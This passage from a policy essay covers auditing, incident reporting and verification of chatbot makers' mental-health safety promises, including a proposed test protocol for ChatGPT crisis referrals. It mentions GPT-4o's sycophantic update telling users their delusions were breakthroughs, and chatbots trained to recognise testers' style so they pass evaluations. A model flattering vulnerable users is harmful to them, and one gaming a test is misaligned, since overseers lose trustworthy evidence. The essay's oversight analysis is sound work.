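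Other requests covered what companies should do after a failure. The states wanted well-documented recall procedures and named executives in charge, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025). 9to5Mac reports that they also asked companies to publish incident logs and response times, and to notify users who had seen dangerous replies. OpenAI could have sent such a notice to everyone who used the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It might have helped users who had spent that weekend being told that their delusion was a breakthrough.

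The companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond, according to The Verge's *State AGs warn Google, Meta, and OpenAI*. Parents can judge a company only by what it does in public, so a private reply to a state does little for them. OpenAI has since released a mental health test that anyone can run, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information for its simulations. These steps are useful, but neither gives an outside group access to an unreleased chatbot and the right to publish whatever it finds.

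An auditor with access to logs could settle disputes that testers can't, such as the one over ChatGPT's missing parental alerts. Finding the crises that a classifier missed is harder. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a crisis, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them at random has about a 90% chance of finding none. The auditor would search more efficiently by reading many conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, plus a smaller random sample of the rest, and then weighting the results to estimate the total number of missed crises.

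Companies can weaken an audit by narrowing its scope, deleting records early or tidying up before the auditor arrives. Georgetown Law's former officials would prefer that government agencies carry out the audits, or at least be able to review them.

### Does the White House accord cover mental health?

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

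1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord's list of risks covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It leaves out suicide, delusions, emotional reliance and harm to children. A company could still ask its auditor to examine sycophancy, since the list isn't exhaustive and sycophancy is arguably a failure of alignment. But the accord doesn't require this, so users can't rely on it to cover mental-health harms. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticizes the accord more broadly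 for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

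Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Character.AI did not sign the accord.

The accord could still help if companies used its audits more widely. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all need to give their auditors written instructions, and each could add mental health to them and publish the results. When the companies name their auditors, reporters could ask each company whether it has done so.

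### What drug side-effect reporting can teach

A drug that looks safe in trials may cause rare harms once millions of people take it. In the US, manufacturers must report any serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days of learning of it, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can also report directly, and the agency publishes a database of reports.

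Drug regulators can notice a pattern in reports without knowing how many people take a drug. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 reports about one drug mention hallucinations, compared with 10 of every 1,000 about other drugs. That fourfold difference is a reason to investigate. A chatbot regulator could compare versions in the same way. A sudden rise, after an update, in the share of reports about delusions might have drawn attention to GPT-4o sooner.

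A chatbot company would have to report any death, hospital admission or psychotic episode that someone had plausibly linked to its product, and say which version the person used. It could try to avoid reporting cases by defining "incident" narrowly or making complaints hard to file. These tactics would be less effective if families and doctors could submit reports directly.

The drug reporting system also has limits that would apply to chatbots. Most side effects go unreported, and publicity can produce a burst of reports about one product. Reports are especially weak evidence when the harm is common even without the product. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual reports of heart attacks could not easily have proved this, because many older people have them without taking Vioxx. The same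 problem applies to suicide and psychosis. Incident reports could reveal which chatbot versions to study, but researchers would need controlled studies to show what harms those versions cause.

### Regular figures and access to data

A company that regularly publishes prevalence figures will sometimes have good reasons to change its definitions. It can keep the trend readable by publishing results from both the old and new methods for one period. If the old method gives 0.15% of users in crisis and the new one gives 0.20% for the same week, readers know that the difference comes from the method. Clinicians should also label a fresh random sample every quarter, because a change to the company's classifier could otherwise look like a change in its users.

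Researchers with access to data could investigate questions that no company has chosen to answer, such as whether conversations become darker after an update or whether people who see a helpline banner click on it. They can do this without reading anyone's chats by sending their analysis code to the company, which runs it on its own computers and returns only totals. The company can withhold totals for very small groups and add a little random noise to the others, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data.

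A company can delay researchers' requests for data or approve only the convenient ones. Georgetown Law's former officials propose asking companies how many requests they refused and why. Researchers can partly avoid the company by asking volunteers to donate their own chat histories. These are real conversations, but the people most ashamed of their chats may not donate them.

### Whistleblowers and monitors

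Some broken promises would never show up in tests or statistics. Workers can reveal that a company skipped a test or overruled a warning, as OpenAI employees did when they told the New York Times about the April 2025 update. Internal documents can support their account if the company disputes it.

Staff who report a broken promise take a risk. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report suspected lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who report catastrophic risks, but a chatbot that flatters people probably doesn't count as one.

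A law could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports in good faith that a company's public safety claim is false. Georgetown Law's former officials also want companies to tell staff how to take concerns to state attorneys general and other regulators. A company could still keep sensitive decisions from most employees, and a single angry employee can be wrong, so a tip is best treated as a reason to get the documents.

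A court-appointed monitor has more power than an ordinary auditor because a judge can punish a company that obstructs the monitor. The states suing OpenAI could ask for one if they win or settle. The monitor could check whether the company made the changes it had agreed to, for as long as the order lasted.

A 2012 settlement with the FTC also required Facebook to hire an outside assessor for its privacy programme. But the accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for a two-year period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC's stricter 2019 order let the agency approve and remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and not rely mainly on what managers say.

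### A checkable version of one promise

In August 2025 OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT's safeguards reliable in long conversations. It gave no date and didn't define "reliable" or "long". A checkable version might read:

> For 12 months from 1 March 2027, ChatGPT will refer adults to a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person in at least 95% of long conversations where clinicians agree they need it. It will do so by its first reply after the last warning sign. It will give needless crisis referrals in no more than 5% of similar conversations without warning signs. "Long" means at least 40 messages from the user.

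The 95% threshold is a matter of judgment, but OpenAI has already claimed more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about self-harm. The limit on needless referrals stops the company from passing by showing everyone a hotline. Verification would work like this:

1. **Scripts.** Every quarter, clinicians write 300 new conversations in which the warning signs appear gradually. They also make a copy of each one without the signs. OpenAI sees neither set in advance.
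2. **Accounts.** Testers run the 600 conversations within two weeks through ordinary adult accounts, half of them free and half paid. They use each script only once.
3. **Grading.** Two clinicians separately grade the replies without knowing which version of ChatGPT wrote them. A third decides when they disagree, and the testers publish how often that happened.
4. **Updates.** OpenAI gives an auditor a dated log of every change to the models, system prompt, classifiers and routing. If a relevant change occurs during a round, the testers start again. They also run an extra round within 30 days of any new default model.
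5. **Comparison with real use.** The auditor checks the scripts against a sample of real long conversations, including some that OpenAI's classifiers didn't flag. If real users are much less explicit, the clinicians rewrite the scripts.
6. **Verdict.** If ChatGPT misses 22 or more of the 300 referrals, the testers run a second round with new scripts. If it misses 22 or more again, OpenAI has broken the promise. The same limits apply to needless referrals.
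7. **Consequences.** The testers publish every result within 30 days, whether or not OpenAI likes it. After a confirmed failure, OpenAI tells users within a week, then fixes the problem or restores an earlier version within a month.

The second round matters because the tests happen so often. A chatbot that succeeds exactly 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of missing 22 or more referrals in one round, and about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in four rounds. Requiring two bad rounds in a row cuts the risk to about one in 400 each quarter. The test would still have about a nine in ten chance of catching a chatbot that succeeds only 90% of the time.

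Even a pass wouldn't show whether people follow the referrals.

### Privacy, cost and other objections

Privacy is the most serious objection to audits and data access, because these conversations are among the most private people have. But most of the plan uses invented users. Only the fifth step involves real chats, and the auditor could read them on OpenAI's premises with identifying details removed. OpenAI's trained staff already review some conversations about self-harm, so a few outside clinicians under the same duty of confidentiality would add little risk. Users should still know about this review in advance and be able to opt out.

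The cost looks manageable for a company with more than a billion users. Suppose each pair of scripts takes a clinician an hour to write, each conversation takes half an hour to run, and two clinicians each spend ten minutes grading it. At $150 an hour for clinicians and $40 for testers, one round would cost about $87,000 and four about $350,000. That could be too much for a small start-up, but it could run one round a year or share scripts and testers with other companies.

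Companies may also train their chatbots just to pass the test. The test should encourage training on long practice conversations if this makes a chatbot better at noticing distress in general, but the chatbot may learn only to recognise the testers' style. Testers can check for this by publishing some old scripts and comparing the chatbot's scores on those with its scores on new ones. A score of 99% on the old scripts and 85% on the new ones would suggest that the company had trained for the test.

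Auditor independence is a problem whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditors, as companies apparently will under the White House accord. An experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, provides good evidence that changing this helps. Some plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

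Chatbot makers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the auditors. Until a law requires this, a company can give its auditor some independence by signing a fixed contract for several years and letting the auditor publish without the company's approval.
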